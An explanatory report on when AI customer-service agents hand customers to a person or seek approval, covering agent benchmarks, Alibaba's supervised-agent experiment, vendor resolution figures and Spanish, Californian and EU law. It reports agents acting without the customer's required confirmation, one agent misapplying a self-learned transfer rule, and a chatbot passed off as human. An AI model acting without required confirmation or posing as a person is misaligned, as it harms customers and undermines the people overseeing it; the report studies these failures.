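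This way of scoring can miss needless transfers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones, because the right outcome is sometimes to change nothing. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should check the booking and refuse. An agent that immediately transferred the customer would also leave the database unchanged, so it would presumably pass. If the task does require a change, a needless transfer fails, but the score doesn't distinguish it from other errors, such as canceling the wrong flight.

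A successor, τ²-bench, adds phone support, in which the customer has to change settings on their own device. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts these tests to Japanese, reports that some of their tasks are still unsolvable after revisions. Such tasks are a particular problem for judging transfers, because handing the conversation to a person may be the best thing the agent can do.

*XYEval* (2026) describes a τ²-bench case that is hard to classify. A customer can't send picture messages and says that a human would solve the problem. The agent tries its remaining fixes, including the Wi-Fi calling setting and app permissions. When none of them works and the customer demands a person again, the agent agrees to the transfer. If the agent overlooked a fix, a better agent wouldn't have needed to transfer the customer, but this one had run out of ideas and was probably right to do so. A company that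 counts such transfers as needless should improve the agent's troubleshooting, because making it more reluctant to transfer would leave the customer stuck.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson about when to transfer. In a phone-support case from *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026), the agent keeps notes from earlier tasks, including a rule to stop and transfer after three failed attempts at the same kind of step. A customer asks which buttons to press to check data roaming. The agent plans to give one simple instruction, but in the next step it applies the rule and tries to transfer the customer instead. The transfer fails because the agent wrote the request in the wrong format.

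Few tests count how often agents misjudge when a person is needed. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) lists one "premature transfer" among the failures it diagnoses on τ²-bench's phone-support tasks, but one case is too few to show much about how common such transfers are.

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with simulated customers who are angry, afraid, disgusted, sad or happy. The customers can leave if the agent wastes their time, and the agent then fails the task. The 580 tasks cover ten areas, including retail, banking and telecom. Most of the agents are models with downloadable weights, so the results don't show what the strongest closed models can do.

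Results depended heavily on which model played the customer. With GLM-5.2 as the customer, the best agent, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 78.6% of attempts and completed 66.5% of tasks on all three tries. With an older Qwen model as the customer, the best agent was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 55.9% and 32.2%. Neither set of figures is a reliable forecast for a company's own customers.

Singh and colleagues had a language model sort the mistakes in 6,961 failed conversations under 15 labels. One label, "wrong transfer", covers customers transferred without cause. It is grouped with policy breaches, emotional neglect and needless friction, and the whole group made up only 4% to 10% of the mistakes in each area, so needless transfers were a small part of the problem in this test. Agents failed mostly because they misread requests or carried out the steps wrongly.

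Singh and colleagues have no label for a missed transfer. The closest, "missed action", covers any required step the agent leaves out. They also made sure every task had a solution the agent could carry out, so the test is better at catching agents that transfer a conversation too soon than agents that keep it too long.

### Voice agents

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents in 213 simulated phone calls to an airline, a hospital's personnel department and an IT helpdesk. In the helpdesk calls, the agent may escalate a problem only after the attempted fixes have failed. Because the final database has to match the expected one exactly, an agent should fail if it raises a ticket too early or never raises one it needed to. This improves on τ-bench, but the main results combine both errors with every other kind of mistake in one task-completion score.

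None of the 12 systems passed more than half of its calls on both accuracy and the caller's experience. The most accurate system, built around GPT-5.4, passed 50% of calls on accuracy but fewer than 1% on experience, mainly because of poor timing. GPT-Realtime-1.5, which processes speech directly, had the best balance, passing 47% of calls on accuracy and 57% on experience. Its estimated chance of getting the same call right five times in a row was only 28%.

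A voice agent may also mishear something and so fail to detect that it needs help. Among systems that first turn speech into text, those that transcribed names and codes more accurately also completed many more tasks. A French accent lowered task completion in these systems by an average of 10 percentage points, and an accent combined with café noise lowered it by 19 points. Systems that process speech directly lost less than five points on average in the combined condition. Callers with an accent would probably need a representative more often than others when the system transcribes speech first. A company should measure missed transfers separately for these callers, because the rate could be high for them even if the overall average is good.

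The simulated caller hangs up once the agent starts a transfer, so the test can't show whether the transfer helped.

### What companies report

Salesforce's figure for Fin, an average resolution rate of 76%, is probably the most prominent in this market. In September, Salesforce presented it as Fin's average across its customers' conversations but did not define a resolution. When Salesforce (2026) announced the purchase in June, it instead cited "examples of AI agents resolving on average 76% of support volume end-to-end". "Support volume" could include conversations that a company never sends to Fin, which would make 76% a much greater achievement. Neither announcement gives a resolution rate for Agentforce.

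How Salesforce calculated the average also matters. If Fin resolves 90% of a small company's 100 conversations and 62% of a large company's 10,000, the average of the two rates is 76%, but Fin has resolved only 62% of all the conversations.

Fin's documentation is clearer, but Fin's assumed resolutions can include customers who gave up after an answer. If those customers needed a person, the company counts a missed transfer as a success.

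Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, provides a more detailed set of figures. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analyzed an experiment on its Taobao marketplace in August 2024. A worker supervised each of the AI agent's chats and could take over at any time. Software also watched for problems and alerted the worker. The agent's 11,069 chats went as follows:

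| What happened | Share of the agent's chats |
|---|---|
| Software detected a request the agent couldn't handle | 44.1% |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% |

The last group, which Wang and colleagues describe as resolved entirely by the agent, may include customers who came back with the same issue. Across all chats in the experiment, including those that people handled, 43% of customers contacted Alibaba again about the same issue within seven days. If the agent's customers came back as often, it permanently settled only about 20% of its chats. The agent received only standard requests, which made up 5.8% of all chats, so it finished about 2% of the total without a person taking over.

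The same agent could therefore have a resolution rate of 35%, 20% or 2%, depending on what the company counts. These figures come from a 2024 system, so they are weak evidence of how much a current agent can resolve. They are more useful as an example of what to publish. Fin's 76% would be much easier to interpret if it came with the share of conversations Fin received and the share of customers who came back.

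### Who gains from a missed transfer

Fin charges $0.99 per resolution, so its maker earns more when fewer conversations reach a person. Suppose that the coffee-machine shop pays this price and every conversation that its agent keeps counts as a resolution:

```
Agent A: 800 × $0.99 = $792
Agent C: 900 × $0.99 = $891
```

The vendor would earn $99 more from Agent C, although 85 of the 100 handoffs it avoids are for customers who needed a person. The shop would seem to gain even more, since at the $9 per handoff assumed earlier, it would save $900 in representatives' time and pay the vendor only $99 of that. The missed transfers would cost the shop money later, through repeat contacts, disputed charges and lost customers, and it might never trace those losses back to the agent.

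The vendors can reasonably reply that needless transfers also cost money, and that Fin withdraws a resolution if the customer comes back for more help. A vendor that kept frustrating its clients' customers would also presumably lose those clients.

But withdrawing the resolution works only if the customer returns to the chat. If the customer gives up or phones the shop instead, the conversation may still count as resolved. Alibaba's measure is stricter because it covers any further contact about the same issue within a week. A shop could write a similar test into its contract and pay only for conversations that pass it.

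The people supervising an agent can have the wrong incentives as well. Alibaba paid its workers for each chat the agent was eligible to handle, whether the agent or the worker finished it, so taking over meant more work for the same pay. This may have discouraged some workers from stepping in early, although the experiment didn't test different ways of paying them.

### How customers react to a handoff

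Alibaba's experiment also offers some evidence about timing. The company randomly chose 302 workers to supervise the agent, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. In chats the agent was eligible to handle, customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale compared with the second group. Repeat contacts didn't change significantly.

Wang and colleagues then compared the agent's chats with similar chats that people had handled from the start:

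| What happened | Repeat contacts | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected a request the agent couldn't handle | No significant change | No significant change |
| The worker stepped in first | Down 3.2 percentage points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | Up 6.0 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Nobody took over | No significant change | Down 0.86 |

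When the agent reached the limit of its abilities and a worker took over, customers were about as satisfied as if they had talked to a person all along. These handoffs came early in the chat, while those that followed signs of frustration came late and went badly. Workers made less effort after the late handoffs. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 in the other takeovers, and were less likely to offer solutions or ask for information, though they showed just as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little hope of rescuing these chats.

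An earlier handoff might have prevented the lower ratings, but this comparison can't show whether it would have. Wang and colleagues matched the chats on 12 characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker, but the software had picked out the agent's chats because the customers were unhappy, and the comparison chats weren't selected that way. Unhappy customers give lower ratings whoever helps them. To measure the effect of timing, a company would have to randomize when the handoff happens.

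The last row suggests that companies may overlook missed transfers if they rely on repeat contacts to find them. Customers who never reached a person were no more likely to contact the shop again, but they gave much lower ratings. Their chats were also about half as long. (Wang and colleagues report a 64.6% reduction, but their estimate is on a logarithmic scale and converts to about 48%.) They attribute the lower ratings to how the agent communicates. If they are right, many customers could wish they had talked to a person even if the agent solved their problems.

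Every Alibaba chat already had a worker assigned, so customers didn't have to queue when the agent needed help. After taking over, workers replied within about 20 seconds on average. A customer who waits 15 minutes for a representative in Omni-Channel may well react much worse, even if the agent chose the right moment to transfer.

The experiment didn't vary how the agent explained the handoff either. In *Agentic Metacognition*, Xu (2025) argues that an agent should tell the user why it can't continue, and reports that adding a monitor to predict failures raised a prototype's success rate from 75.8% to 83.6%. This is very weak evidence for handoffs, because the monitored version made only three in 517 runs and only one of those ended in success, so they can't account for the improvement. The average run lasted about a tenth of a millisecond, too short for a person to have read an explanation.

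The shop could test this by giving half of its customers a plain transfer message and also telling the other half the reason and the expected wait. It would then compare how many customers in each group left before a representative accepted the chat and how many contacted the shop again within a week.

### Knowing when to ask for approval

An agent can make the same two mistakes with approvals, asking when it doesn't need to or acting when it should have asked. Its judgement matters most when a company lets the model choose whether to ask, as in Oracle's expense-claim example, instead of setting a fixed rule like Stripe's.

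The customer-service tests above barely measure this judgement. τ-Emotion-Bench and EVA-Bench simulate a customer but not a manager whom the agent could ask about a refund. They partly cover customer confirmation. EVA-Bench checks whether the agent acts without a required confirmation, but only as part of a broader accuracy measure. Singh and colleagues examined policy violations, including actions the customer hadn't confirmed. Even among the stronger models, the violation rate reached about 91% in telecom with some of the simulated emotions. An agent that often acts without the customer's confirmation might also act without a manager's approval, but the test doesn't measure that.

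*HAS-Bench* (2026) comes closer. It tests agents that work together with people, and scores safety separately on tasks where a safety-critical step needs authorization. It also shows that involving a person can do harm. In 13 coding and research tasks, agents succeeded under one arrangement for human participation but failed under another. A language model that reviewed the failures attributed seven to a person intervening too early and six to redundant or distracting input. It found no case where the person misled the agent. For a shop, this is another reason not to have the agent ask about everything.

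A good test of approval requests would need some actions that require approval and some that don't. Otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by asking every time, much as an agent that does nothing can pass many of τ-bench's airline tasks.

The coffee-machine shop could run such a test safely on its own refunds. Before each refund, the agent would record whether it thinks a manager should approve it, but the payment system's fixed rule would decide what happens. The shop could then count how often the agent would have skipped a required approval and how often it would have asked for an unnecessary one. If the agent disagreed with the rule, someone should check the refund before concluding that the agent was wrong, because the rule might be wrong instead. For example, if the agent has noticed a customer claiming the same missing parcel twice, it may have a good reason to ask about a $40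 refund that the rule would allow.

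## Does the law require a person to talk to or a person to decide?

Some laws give customers a right to talk to a person, while others require a person to take part in certain decisions about them. A conversation handoff can satisfy a right to talk to someone, even if the representative changes nothing. An action approval puts a person into the decision, even if the customer never talks to her. A company that relies on only one of them may comply with one law and break another. (Neither type of law is mainly about false advice, the issue in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.)

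### The right to reach a person

Spain's new customer-service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), bars companies from offering only a chatbot or an answering machine. Customers must be able to ask for a person at any point in a conversation with a bot. That person must identify themselves and answer the customer directly, in real time. Companies must answer 95% of these requests in under three minutes "on average".

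The law applies to companies of any size that provide certain basic services, such as electricity, water, passenger transport and post. It also applies to other companies that sell mainly to consumers in Spain if, in the previous year, they had at least 250 employees, turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Companies based abroad are covered too. A small coffee-machine shop would be exempt unless it belonged to a larger group.

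The three-minute rule is less precise than it looks, because it combines a percentage with an average. Suppose that a company gets 100 requests for a person. It answers 85 after one minute and 10 after 15 minutes, and takes even longer over the last five:

```
Average wait for the fastest 95 = (85 × 1 + 10 × 15) / 95 = 2.5 minutes
Answered within three minutes   = 85 / 100                = 85%
```

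The company passes if the law limits the average wait, but fails if it limits each of the 95 waits separately. Until a regulator or court settles this, aiming to meet the stricter reading would be safer.

Some common setups could break the Spanish rules under either reading. A company can't cut off a customer because the wait is long, which rules out the "janitor" bot that apologizes and closes the chat in Omni-Channel. Fin's approval pause is also risky, because the three minutes may pass before an employee notices that the customer has asked for a person.

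A company that sells online has to provide customer service for as long as customers can buy from it. Read literally, this rule requires a shop that takes orders at 3 a.m. to have a person available then, so an agent that offers transfers only during office hours wouldn't comply.

The law took effect on 28 December 2025, and its binding provision gives companies 12 months to adapt, although the preamble mentions six. *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela* (2026), from the legal publisher El Derecho, gives the deadline as 28 December 2026. Phone and internet companies follow a weaker rule. They can use bots as long as they ultimately provide a person, and their customers have no right to a supervisor.

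California's rule starts on 1 January 2027 and is looser. It covers only businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the official summary and definitions in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). When a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, describes this as a right to a person within 15 minutes or an appointment within one business day. This slightly overstates the rule, because a business that makes a good-faith effort but takes 20 minutes may still have complied.

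Only public prosecutors can enforce the California law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. An early version set the limit at five minutes and required a complaints process for customers who couldn't reach anyone, but lawmakers dropped both requirements. The final law also bans these businesses from presenting a chatbot as human, as Cursor did with "Sam".

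The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), a bill, would go further than either law. Any for-profit business that uses AI for customer service would have to disclose this at the start of each conversation and, if the customer asked, transfer them "immediately" to a person located in the United States. The bill has no minimum company size and no exception for closed offices, though the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection, would write more detailed rules. Businesses would also have to report to the commission every year whether they had complied.

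These duties would begin one year after the bill became law, which looks unlikely to happen soon. The Senate sent the bill to a committee in July 2025, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) followed in August. The Lobby's bill tracker, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), showed no further Senate action by April 2026. Both versions will lapse if Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January.

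### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has applied since 2018. It covers decisions that software makes alone, using personal data, and that have legal effects for someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company can make such a decision only if a contract with that person requires it, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

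The article doesn't define human intervention, but European data-protection authorities did in guidelines they finalized in 2018. Under the guidelines, the review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data, including anything the customer adds. A representative who can only explain a decision therefore doesn't provide human intervention.

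The guidelines don't bind courts, but at least one court has taken a similar view. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts. It treated the decisions as automated because Uber hadn't shown that its employees' involvement was more than symbolic.

The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use, so companies should check the current text before relying on it.

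Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires an employee to approve every decision.

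Most customer service isn't high-risk under the Act. An agent that handles refunds or delivery questions isn't on the list, but an agent could be if a company uses it for one of these purposes:

- assessing whether someone is creditworthy, except to detect fraud
- assessing risk or setting prices for life or health insurance
- evaluating eligibility for public benefits on behalf of a public authority
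- sorting emergency calls
- recognizing emotions from biometric data, such as a caller's voice

A voice agent that detects distress in a caller's tone so it can transfer them to a person would probably count as a high-risk emotion recognition system, even if the company is trying to help. An agent that detects distress only from written words probably wouldn't, because the text of a message isn't biometric data.

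Borderline cases are still unsettled. For example, a company might argue that its agent only collects information for a loan application and doesn't assess the applicant. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

Companies also have more time than the Act originally gave them. According to National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies, the new date for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. A customer-service agent would normally fall under the 2027 date.

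### A refused refund

Suppose that a large chain in Spain refuses to refund the $480 coffee machine, and an online bank there refuses someone a €5,000 loan. In both cases, an AI agent delivers the refusal. The two safeguards would do as follows:

| Duty | Handoff to a representative | Approval by an unseen employee | How settled this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund: right to reach a person | Enough, if she answers in time | Not enough | Clear from the law's text |
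| Refund: Article 22 | Usually not required | Usually not required | Open, especially if the shop owes the refund |
| Loan: right to reach a person | Enough | Not enough | Clear, except for the time limit |
| Loan: Article 22 | Enough only if she can change the decision or have it reviewed | Enough if the review is genuine and includes the customer's arguments | Mostly regulators' guidance |
| Loan: AI Act, Article 14 | Not enough by itself | Can be part of the solution | Clear in outline, but details are open |

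The chain satisfies the right to reach a person even if the representative can only repeat the refusal. Spain's law requires her to have suitable training but doesn't mention any power to grant refunds. A dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor, who has to take over in the same conversation. If that isn't possible within three minutes, the company can contact the customer later the same working day. The law doesn't require the supervisor to be able to grant refunds either.

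The duty to give reasons may help the customer more. According to BOE, a company that rejects a complaint must respond to every point the customer raised, and a generic answer isn't enough. If the customer writes that the agent called an exception likely, the chain must address that, which it can't do properly if a summary omitted the agent's remark. The general deadline is 15 working days, or five days for complaints about billing and wrongful charges.

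An approver can't satisfy the right to reach a person if the customer never talks to her. A finance manager who refuses a refund from Slack isn't answering the customer directly, even though Fin's "Reviewed by" label shows her first name. California's law probably leads to the same result because, according to CalMatters, it defines a customer service agent as a person who provides "direct" service or support.

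Article 22 probably doesn't cover the refusal of a goodwill refund. The customer has no legal right to one, and for most people, losing $480 is less serious than being denied a loan.

The answer is less certain if the agent has misread the delivery date and the customer is still within the refund window. The customer could argue that the software has denied them a contractual right and that this is a legal effect. The chain could reply that the right still exists and the customer can enforce it in court. The guidelines count cancelling a contract as a legal effect, but that doesn't settle whether wrongly refusing a refund is one. A company can avoid the argument by having someone with authority review any refusal a customer disputes.

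### A refused loan

The bank needs both a person to talk to and a person who can decide. Spain's amended banking law requires banks to give customers access to a person, and bans automated answering as the only service. The banking law doesn't contain the three-minute target, but the general customer-service law fills gaps in the banking rules, so it is unclear whether the target applies to banks.

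Article 22 can clearly apply to the loan, because the GDPR's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If the bank's agent transfers the applicant to a representative who can't change the result, the applicant has someone to talk to but hasn't had human intervention as the guidelines describe it.

The bank could solve this by having the representative send the case to a credit officer. If the applicant explained that the software counted a debt they had already repaid, the representative would pass this on with the evidence, and the officer would decide again. Article 22 gives the applicant a right to express their view but doesn't specify a conversation, so an approver they never meet seems able to satisfy it, as long as the applicant's arguments reach her.

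If the bank requires approval only before the agent pays out money, the officer never sees the refused applicants, who are most likely to need the protection of Article 22. As with refused refunds, the bank would have to require approval for refusals too, or offer a proper review afterwards.

If an officer genuinely decides before the refusal goes out, the decision isn't fully automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. But an officer who approves refusals out of habit, as many approvers do after a long run of requests, wouldn't meet the guidelines' standard.

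A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes relying on such an officer even riskier. The court held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on it. An applicant could argue the same about an agent's recommendation that the bank's officers almost always follow. But the ruling concerned a score from an outside agency, so the bank can't be sure how a court would decide.

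Consumer loan applicants can still have a right to a review after an officer has genuinely approved the decision. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment *involves* automated processing of their data. They can ask for an explanation, give their view and request a review of the decision.

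From December 2027, the bank will also have to consider Article 14 of the AI Act. A handoff after the refusal doesn't help much if nobody can override the credit assessment. An approval step lets the officer override it, but she also has to understand the assessment. A card that shows only "Score: 41. Decline?" would be a poor way to meet the requirement, because she would need to know what information the score used, where the system tends to be wrong and how to correct a mistake. If the agent only passes on a result from separate scoring software, these requirements would probably apply to that software and not to the agent.
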